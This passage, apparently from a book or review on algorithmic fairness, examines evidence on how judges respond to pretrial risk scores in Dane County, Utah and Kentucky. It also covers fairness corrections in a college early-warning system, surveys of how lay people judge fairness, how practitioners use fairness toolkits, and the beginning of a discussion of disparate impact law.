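In the experiments on transfer, nobody's release or treatment depended on a model's predictions. The example of the invented court showed that judges could undo a tool's demographic parity, but it is not evidence that real judges do so. To test the framing claim, researchers have to watch officials use a score and then find out what happens to the people scored.

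When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court if released, so nobody can simply count the people jailed by mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

### Volunteers who see a risk score

Researchers can get around the problem by asking volunteers to assess past cases whose outcomes are already known. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk scores for the defendants they assessed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants who saw the scores made more accurate predictions than those who did not, and their false positive rates fell for both Black and white defendants. But their predictions were still clearly less accurate than the algorithm's.

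*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) reports that participants were more likely to raise their estimate above the score when the defendant was Black. People's predictions can therefore be skewed by race even when the score means the same thing for both groups.

This difference supports the framing claim, since an auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed it. The result also counts against the hope that human judgment will correct an unfair tool, because the participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the score. *Man and machine* also describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. If advice changes predictions this rarely, its fairness may matter less than either side of the debate assumes.

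Volunteers who predict defendants' risk at a computer don't hear from a defense lawyer, and nobody blames them if someone they rated low-risk commits a crime. They also only make predictions, while a judge has to decide what to do. A judge could accept that a defendant has a 40% risk of missing court and still think jail would be wrong.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score with real judges. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA scores a person's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or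 sex. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, which judges are free to ignore.

At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. This made the two groups of cases comparable, so researchers could attribute any difference larger than expected by chance to the printout.

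The first analysis covered 1,891 people, whom the researchers followed for a year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later used a slightly updated version of the same data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) to compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | Without the printout | With the printout |
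|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, in each case toward the PSA's recommendation, and the two effects almost canceled out. Even judges who saw the printout rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail. An auditor who knew only that the PSA recommended cash bail for 35% of these people would have overestimated the share who received it by about ten percentage points.

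The judges' response also differed by sex. These shares come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| Share who received cash bail | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 16% |
| Men | 26% | 28% |
| White men | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12, although the PSA doesn't use sex. The gap between white and non-white men barely changed. Raw rates can mislead because men and women may pose different risks, so the researchers also compared people who would respond to bail in the same way. They sorted people into those who would behave well whatever the judge decided, those whom bail would keep from misbehaving, and those who would misbehave regardless. On this approach, decisions are fair if people of the same kind are treated the same whatever their group. By that test, the printout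 seemed to widen the existing gap between the sexes, most clearly when the outcome was violent crime, and had no significant effect on the racial gap among men.

Nobody can observe which kind a person belongs to, so these estimates depend on a statistical model. The sample also included only 400 women. Still, this is the kind of effect the framing trap predicts. The software treats a man and a woman with the same age and record identically, and no test of its inputs would reveal that judges might respond to it differently for men and women.

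### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Randomization also offers a way around the selective labels problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out. A judge makes a false positive error by setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Among everyone in the trial,

share who wrongly received cash bail = share who would behave well on a signature bond − share who received one and behaved well

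The first quantity on the right is unknown, but because the clerks in effect assigned the printouts at random, it should be about the same with and without them, so it drops out when researchers compare the two sets of cases. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 494 of 943 people without a printout (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime, as did 503 of 948 people with one (53.1%). The printout therefore reduced false positives by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy for any outcome.

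They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions alone. No court had tried this, so the data gave only a range for each type of error. Even so, the PSA would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and the difference was especially large for non-white people. They found that a large language model also did worse than the judge.

Whether the judge was better overall depends on the weight given to each type of error. For missed court dates, the evidence favored the judge if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed hearing. For violent crime, it favored the judge even if an unnecessary order counts only 0.35 times as much as a new offense. The evidence did not favor the PSA at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

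In Dane County, human discretion spared many people from a harsh tool, which should worry those who assume that discretion spoils a fair one. But the result supports the main point of the framing claim, because the tool's own error rates would have been a poor measure of the court's mistakes.

### Changed decisions and unchanged outcomes

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarized the county's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The full trial covered hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, the share with a signature bond was 58% without the printout and 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%.

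These changes in decisions had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The lack of improvement in racial fairness was disappointing because the county had begun looking into risk scores partly out of concern about racial disparities, though Griffin and colleagues also found no harm.

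They suggest two explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across scores. Bail itself may also have little influence, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on one kind of bail but not another. If so, even a much better score would have had little effect.

The finding about days in jail complicates the usual remedy for the framing trap, which is to include the judge in the system being evaluated. Some people pay cash bail and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities want to hold them. Auditing bail decisions instead of recommendations would bring an auditor closer to the outcome that matters, but would still not show who stayed in jail.

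The trial took place in only one county and tested the effect of giving judges a printout, not the effect of reforming a bail system. Judges who saw the PSA in half of their cases might also have started to assess risk the same way in the other half, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this kind of problem by simulating judges who respond to the Dane County scores in different ways and checking how the trial's estimated effect would change.

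### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests from a second trial of the PSA, run in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing, and a coin-flip procedure determined whether each defendant's file included the PSA.

The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. In Utah, judges set cash bail for someone the tool would have released without cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see its recommendation, and in 46.1% when they did. As a share of the people the tool favored releasing, those figures are about 80% and 72%.

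Using the PSA encouraged harsh judges in one state to be more lenient, but following it in another state would have made lenient judges' decisions harsher. This comparison is better evidence about portability than testing a model on different datasets, because it comes from working courts. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, because each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning PSA scores into recommendations, and the people police arrest may differ too. A county would need to know how harsh its judges already are to predict whether the PSA would reduce its use of bail.

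The Utah records also show why it is hard to tell whether an override was right. Among cases without the PSA in which the tool would have recommended release, 9.8% of people the judge released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Judges may have noticed warning signs that the score missed, or bail may have made rearrest more likely, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't settle the matter.

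They propose to stop treating risk as the only relevant quantity. A risk score estimates what a person will do without intervention, so it does not distinguish people whom bail would deter from people whom it would not. A "triage score" would also account for what the person would do under bail and how bad each combination of decision and result would be. Whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA then depends on those judgments of harm. The more harmful one considers bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA are better.

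### Two accounts of Kentucky

Trials in a few counties can't show how a tool affects a whole state. Megan Stevenson (2018) used court records to study the introduction of a pretrial risk score across Kentucky. Narayanan quotes her main finding that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, though not because the score was more racially biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within counties, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

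This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical state with two counties. Judges there release half of all defendants before they start using the tool, and afterward they treat Black and white defendants in the same county identically.

| | Rural county | Urban county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Released before, either group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
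| White defendants released after | 70% | 55% | 64% |
| Black defendants released after | 70% | 55% | 58% |

A six-point racial gap has opened across the state but not within either county. Testing the score or any one judge wouldn't reveal it.

Albright (2019) studied how Kentucky judges departed from the tool's recommendations. According to the summary in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the tool ultimately did not increase releases overall.

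Unequal overrides can result from differences between counties, which Stevenson seems to blame, as well as from unequal treatment, which Albright seems to blame. If the tool in the invented state had recommended release for everyone, the judges there would have overruled it for 36% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants, even though no judge treated the races differently.

Both findings could also hold within a single county, because Stevenson measured the change in release rates and Albright measured how often judges overrule the tool. Suppose a tool recommends release for everyone, and releases rise from 60% to 70% for white defendants and from 50% to 60% for Black defendants. Both groups gain equally, as Stevenson found, yet judges still overrule the tool for 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants. Judges were already harsher toward Black defendants, and the ten-point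 gap did not change after the tool was introduced.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on the facts about race. They would conflict on the cause if the gap in overrides had grown within counties after the tool arrived, since Stevenson found that Black and white defendants in the same county had similar gains. Albright's finding that releases did not rise overall is consistent with Stevenson's increases only if they were small or temporary. The cause matters for policy because a state could respond to Stevenson's result by persuading urban judges to use the tool, while judges who discount it for Black defendants would need closer supervision.

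Neither study had a randomized comparison, so other changes in Kentucky's courts may have played a part. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites similar findings from earlier studies, in which uneven compliance with scores contributed to wider gaps between rich and poor defendants and between Black and white defendants. Only a study of many courts could have found Stevenson's geographic pattern, because even a perfect trial in one Kentucky county would have shown equal gains and missed the growing gap across the state.

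### Reasons for overruling a score

Virginia gives its judges risk scores at sentencing. According to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that only some judges appeared to use them. *Man and machine* lists the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race among the characteristics that predicted when judges departed from the score-based advice.

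Age is the most interesting of these for the formalism trap. Young people reoffend more often, so youth tends to raise a risk score. Many judges also think young people deserve less blame, which is a reason for a shorter sentence. A judge may therefore agree with the prediction behind a 19-year-old's high score and still give a light sentence. Narayanan cites the Virginia study as evidence that judges often override scores for moral reasons that the designers left out.

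Judges' leniency toward young defendants can change the rates that group fairness metrics compare. If one racial group's defendants are younger on average, this leniency will lower that group's sentences relative to its risk scores, even if no judge considers race. An auditor would need to know the judges' reasons before calling the difference unfair.

But *Ghosting the Machine* finds that Virginia judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. *Man and machine* suggests that bias against people outside the judge's own group may explain this. Court records can't prove that explanation, because judges see things about a case that researchers don't. Still, a court can't simply defend discretion in general, because the same discretion that let Virginia's judges be lenient with young defendants may also have let them punish Black defendants more.

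Staff discretion can also reduce a racial disparity. In Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *Ghosting the Machine* describes a study in which call screeners considered the whole case and allowed for the tool's limitations, and so made the Black–white gap in investigations smaller than it would have been under the algorithm alone. An audit of only the algorithm would have overstated the disparity that families faced.

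Most people who overrule an algorithm's score probably don't improve on its predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides and found that 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently by using information it lacked. The other 90% did no better than the algorithm, so a court that wanted accurate predictions would have reason to limit their overrides. The court would first have to identify the more skilled judges, and it would still need to allow overrides for reasons other than predictive accuracy, such as a defendant's youth.

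The most optimistic estimates for algorithms come from a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). According to the results Narayanan quotes, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These gains come from better predictions, which suggests that evaluating predictions separately has some value. But the simulation assumes that someone carries out the policy. In Dane County, judges rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, and the algorithm's printout had no measurable effect on crime or jail days.

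### Trials, records and reforms

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had better results with the PSA than Dane County did. In 2014 it replaced an older risk tool with the PSA and changed related policies at the same time. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county then released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges.

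The two results are compatible. The Dane County trial changed only whether the judge had a printout, so it gives a fairly clean estimate of the printout's effect. MDRC studied a whole package of changes in Mecklenburg, which may have worked mainly because of the new policies. A county considering reform would probably learn more from the Mecklenburg results, but they wouldn't show whether it needed to buy a score.

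Comparisons of a court before and after a change are much more common than trials and easier to get wrong. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* reviewed 21 articles on whether 13 risk tools affected racial and ethnic groups unequally. About half of the articles were peer-reviewed and used before-and-after designs. *Man and machine* describes a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

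These studies don't show how common the framing trap is, because researchers have studied only a handful of places, often ones with a controversial tool or a county willing to run a trial. There, officials' responses to the scores regularly changed outcomes in ways the scores alone would not have predicted, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. The safest conclusion is that an audit of the model can't predict what will happen to people without information about how officials use it.

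### Fairness corrections for welfare and college advising

The PSA's designers left out race and sex, but the court studies didn't test tools adjusted to equalize a particular metric. Amsterdam made this kind of adjustment to Smart Check, a model to help it choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city piloted the adjusted model and then dropped it, and Lighthouse Reports and its partners published an investigation of the project in 2025. The case shows that a city can take fairness metrics seriously and still end up with a model it doesn't want to use. One pilot can't show how often this happens, and a city may drop a model because it is unfair, inaccurate or unpopular.

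Many public bodies have less control than Amsterdam had, because they buy software whose inner workings they can't change. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, examined what such a buyer can achieve. They studied early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students will fail to complete their programs, so advisors can offer help. A public college in Ontario supplied 168,550 records of first-semester students. The team couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica and treated it as a black box whose outputs they could adjust.

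The researchers tested six published methods for making the predictions fairer, adapting some of them, on the held-back records of 42,138 students. One method aimed to predict success equally often for the men and women who did succeed. The table presents that method's results in terms of who ends up on an advisor's list.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful women wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% |
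| Successful men wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Struggling women missed | 56.1% | 83.7% |
| Struggling men missed | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap in error rates between men and women shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 for successful students, and from 15.5 to 10.3 for struggling ones. The gap in how often the system flagged men and women also fell, from 10.8 points to 4.9. A college tracking demographic parity or equalized odds would have seen progress on both. Yet the system now missed about three quarters of the struggling men and more than four fifths of the struggling women, an example in real student records of the leveling down that philosophers had warned about.

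McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the numbers on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. They don't accuse colleges of deception. A buyer who can adjust only the outputs may have no better option, and advisors see only the resulting list.

Two other methods widened a gap because the team's versions treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The team repeated the process with 20 random starting points and got the same result each time.

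When the researchers set the methods to help whichever group had the lower predicted success rate, one method reduced the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6. It also raised the share of struggling domestic students the system missed, from 43.8% to 49.9%. Another method, which had previously changed 706 predictions, changed none.

It isn't obvious which group was better off at the start. A high predicted success rate spares students the stigma of a flag, but it also keeps struggling students from getting help. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged on this metric, yet they treat the students whom the system misses as the main victims. They also warn that neither group size nor predicted success establishes who is disadvantaged, which applies here.

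A sixth method came close to equal selection rates by flagging about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would then have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Advisors couldn't use a list that long to decide whom to see first, even though the method might look good in a fairness benchmark.

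This study has a large gap as a test of the framing claim. The students were real, but no advisor ever worked from the corrected lists, and nobody could check whether the replica made the same predictions as the vendor's system. The evidence comes from one college, which also records students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful. The exact percentages may not apply to any product on the market. The results do show that a metric can improve while a system gets worse at its intended task, and that a buyer who sees only the metric wouldn't notice.

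They do not show how much students lose by being missed. McConvey and colleagues point to limited evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled. If it doesn't, identifying the right students may make as little difference as the printouts did in Dane County. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which flagged students advisors contact and comparing how many in each group finish their programs.

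## Surveys and interviews on what counts as fair

The idea of a formalism trap assumes that fairness includes things like being heard and being judged on relevant facts. Researchers have asked ordinary people what they think is fair, and the answers include considerations that group fairness metrics leave out. In experiments published in 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues described algorithmic decisions about matters such as loans and car insurance to participants, some of whom objected to the indignity of being reduced to a percentage. In the same year, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about which facts a criminal risk score may fairly use. Their answers depended partly on how relevant and reliable a fact was and whether the defendant had any control over it.

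By 2022, Christopher Starke and colleagues had reviewed 58 studies of perceived fairness. But early experiments rarely varied a system's procedure and its accuracy separately, so they couldn't show whether people wanted a chance to appeal for its own sake or only because it might correct a mistake.

### Job seekers choose a hiring system

Someone who values appeals only for correcting mistakes should value them more when a system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this prediction in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be judged by. Six features of the systems varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, which was 10%, 20% or 30%.

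| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 points |
| A human decides among applicants the AI has passed, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review their case | 15.6 points |
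| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

At a company with 1,000 qualified applicants, an appeal could help up to 100 people at the lowest error rate and 300 at the highest, yet job seekers valued it about equally at both. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so the researchers also tested whether they could rule out a change of five percentage points or more, having decided in advance that anything smaller was negligible. They could for appeals, the option of a human evaluation and bias audits. For the first two, they could also rule out a change of more than three points.

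Job seekers didn't value human involvement more when the error rate was higher, either. It raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points when the error rate was 10% and by 23.9 points when it was 30%. Job seekers slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had passed. That preference didn't grow with the error rate, although only the human who saw every application could pass someone the AI would have rejected.

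This is good evidence that people want more from a procedure than fewer errors, though other explanations are possible. Job seekers may have doubted that appeals would work at a company whose system made so many mistakes. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort.

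The low value applicants placed on the bias audit is weak evidence that they care little about gaps between groups. They learned only whether an audit was available, not what it had found, and the error rates covered all applicants together. A better test would be a choice between a system with equal error rates and one that wrongly rejected twice as many women as men.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of human involvement matters. In a lending study that Wang and colleagues cite, adding a human supervisor did not change perceived fairness, perhaps because the supervisor didn't clearly have the final say. In another, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it.

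### Evidence in favor of metrics

People care about outcomes. In the hiring experiment, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% mattered about as much as putting a human in charge and clearly more than offering an appeal. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study that varied the fairness of a candidate-shortlisting algorithm. Participants rated the fairer versions as fairer and trusted them more, so people can notice at least some of what a formal definition of fairness measures.

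*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that support for equal rates depends on where a gap seems to come from. The study asked 85 people, most of whom had some technical knowledge, to rate cancer-detection models for two groups, Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three ways a joint model could perform.

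| Joint model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the better result for both | 88% | 88% |
| Gives both the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keeps the original gap | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal treatment when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, keeping the gap got the highest average rating. This is strange, because the first option would detect cancer better in Race B without making Race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original results as a reference point. However, the evidence that participants preferred keeping the gap to the first option was weaker than the evidence that they preferred it to the average.

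Participants' ratings also seemed to depend on how much data each group had. When the model did better for the group with less data, participants tended to favor keeping the gap, presumably because the other group's cancers were harder to detect. When it did better for the group with more data, they rated the three options similarly. Hedden's coins and Hinsch's example of sparse data on successful women differ in the same way.

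These results are a weak guide to public opinion. The researchers recruited participants partly through their university's electrical engineering and computer science department, and only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the inclusion criteria. Calling the groups Race A and Race B also removed the history that, according to Hellman and Kohler-Hausmann, explains why some distinctions are wrong. People might be less willing to accept worse cancer detection for Black patients than for an unnamed group.

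Telling people about injustice can lower their ratings of fairness, but sometimes only slightly. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told some participants that hiring decisions were unjust to marginalized groups. This lowered their ratings of how fair hiring procedures were, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in those ratings and didn't affect other judgments of fairness in hiring. In a similar test about bail, ratings of how fairly people were treated in person fell by about twice as much as the ratings of hiring procedures had.

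Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favored them. A company that surveyed only successful applicants would therefore overestimate how fair applicants as a whole consider its algorithm.

### Criteria that lay people write

Most surveys ask people to choose among definitions written by experts, but Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let people write their own in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. They gave 18 people without AI training a model that rated borrowers as good or bad credit risks. They explained eight existing metrics to the participants and helped them turn their ideas into rules that a computer could check. The participants produced 47 criteria.

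| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about procedure | 18 |

More than half of the 18 procedural rules excluded certain facts from the model. One participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Other rules ranked the facts. One allowed gender and age in the model as long as they had no effect, and required credit history to count most.

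When participants chose an existing metric, they rarely applied it to the groups that auditors usually compare. Only 2 of the 15 criteria concerned age or gender, and the other 13 used characteristics that the law doesn't usually protect. One of these required creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as creditworthy people in other jobs.

The results support the claim that common metrics miss much of what people mean by fairness. They don't support the stronger claim that no formula could capture it, since a program could check all 47 criteria. But the criteria could be checked partly because the task asked participants for rules that could be calculated. Participants could use the software to write rules about how a model uses facts, but not to say that they wanted to speak to the loan officer.

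### Fairness outside the United States

Starke and colleagues noted that the evidence in their review came almost entirely from Western democracies. This gap is serious because, under the portability trap, metrics should fit some societies worse than others. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues studied one such society in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), using 36 interviews and an analysis of how organizations there used algorithms.

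Sambasivan and colleagues found that several common assumptions did not hold in India. An American audit might compare races, but an Indian one would also need to consider caste and religion. Family members often share a phone, so data that seem to describe one person may come from several. People harmed by an algorithm may also have little practical chance of challenging it. The researchers warned that adjusting models to local conditions could merely make them look fair when their makers are so remote from the communities affected.

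An auditor could deal with the first problem by adding caste to the usual table of errors. But the table would still be unreliable if the records mixed up different people, and a rejected applicant would still have nobody to complain to. The interviews can't show how common these problems are or how most Indians would rank competing ideas of fairness.

The available data differ even among wealthy countries. A data scientist in Sweden told researchers that datasets there don't commonly record race, so an auditor using an American template might be unable to fill in its table.

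Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, give a more extreme example from Rio de Janeiro, where Uber drivers died after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas. They argue that no metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence and geography. That is too strong, since a city could count how often drivers from different neighborhoods receive dangerous routes. But someone would first have to know where the militias were and realize that the audit should cover this danger.

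### What opinion can establish

These studies show that many people hold procedural and local ideas of fairness, which is evidence against the claim that the ordinary concept is only about outcomes. They don't show that those ideas are correct, just as wide acceptance of a caste system wouldn't make it fair.

Popular rules can also have effects that their supporters wouldn't want. Many of the lay people who wrote their own criteria wanted to remove gender or other personal facts from the model. Yet in Goel and colleagues' diabetes example, ignoring race could cause Asian patients to miss a screening they needed. Someone who learned this might change their mind, or might still object to using race on principle. A survey that recorded only their first answer couldn't show which they would do.

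The averages in the hiring experiment reflect how strongly people feel as well as how many agree, so a minority with strong views can outweigh an indifferent majority. People may also use a system without approving of it. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

Opinion is better evidence for the claim that fairness is contested, because that claim is partly about what people think. When eighteen people wrote fairness criteria for the same credit model, they differed on which facts to allow, which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Opinion can also give an institution a reason to act. If applicants want to be able to appeal, an employer has some reason to let them, even if appeals rarely change the result.

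### Fairness in software research

Valença and de Souza Santos compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in outcomes, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 human sciences papers, 23 described fairness as shaped by history, power and inequality, and seven discussed refusing to build some technologies.

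The comparison probably exaggerates the divide. It included papers from the human sciences only if they examined the social effects of algorithms or criticized engineers' approaches to them, which favored critics. The humanities are less united than they appear in the comparison, since philosophers such as Hedden and Hinsch each defend a formal criterion. The engineers were also less narrow than they appear, since 19 of their reviews defined fairness to include how decisions are made, and many named context as a difficulty.

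### How developers use metrics

Developers use these metrics much less than the research literature might suggest. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein et al., 2018) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams and a survey of another 267. Researchers had concentrated on definitions and correcting algorithms, but practitioners were often more concerned with collecting better data and auditing systems when they knew little about users' demographics.

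More recent interviews suggest the gap remains. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose experience covered 23 countries. Only 3 reported using explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, and 12 had little or no fairness evaluation (some people fell into more than one category). Sixteen said fairness played no part when they weighed performance against deadlines, and one practitioner called it "a cherry on top of the cake".

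Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a group comparison. Suppose a model is right about 828 of 900 people in group A and 72 of 100 in group B. It is 90% accurate overall, but 92% accurate for group A and only 72% for group B. A team that checked only overall accuracy would miss this gap, which even the simplest group metric would reveal. Selbst and colleagues' warning about relying too heavily on fairness metrics does not yet apply to such a team.

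When developers do use fairness software, it can influence how they define the problem. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 practitioners to build a model that would help a school decide which pupils needed tutoring. The practitioners then explored two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, while thinking aloud. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories after realizing that the toolkits supported this better.

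If a school predicts only "pass" or "fail", a pupil who will narrowly fail gets the same label as one who will fail badly, although the second may need much more help. An auditor could then find equal error rates without knowing whether the neediest pupils had received tutoring.

Most participants also copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes such as sex. None considered whether these could be inferred from other data. But the participants were using the toolkits for the first time and had only about half an hour to explore them. Several said they would want advice from education or legal experts before doing such work in practice.

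Time pressure may lead to similar shortcuts at work. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) adds that many tools are hard to learn and poorly documented, which gives developers another reason to copy an example.

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 practitioners about why they used fairness toolkits. Expected usefulness best predicted whether people intended to use one, but habit best predicted whether they actually did, with a standardized coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for intention. Habit could lead a team to check every product or to reuse an old setting where it doesn't belong, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

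None of these studies followed a team as it moved a metric from one product to another, so they are only indirect evidence about careless reuse. They show that a toolkit's defaults can shape a developer's choices. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) presents a flowchart meant to improve those choices, which uses twelve criteria to match a metric to its context. The flowchart could stop a developer from copying the first example if someone on the team knows the setting well enough to answer its questions.

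Some practitioners know that passing a fairness test proves little. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, writing mainly as data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue that a demand for "fair algorithms" means almost nothing until society decides which groups to protect and which differences are unjust. They imagine a developer who carefully checks a hiring tool for bias by gender and nationality. Her boss points out that the tool might still discriminate by religion or political opinion, and that the team can't check because it never collected that data.

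## Legal tests of discrimination compared with numerical metrics

Several fairness toolkits offer a measure called "disparate impact", a term from American employment law. In law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group, such as a race or sex, more than others and the employer can't justify it. In the toolkits, it is a ratio of two selection rates, which doesn't show whether the practice is neutral or whether the employer can justify it. Courts have spent half a century deciding what they need to know besides a ratio, though Selbst and colleagues don't treat the law as the final authority on fairness.

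### How a disparate impact case proceeds

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements disproportionately held back Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

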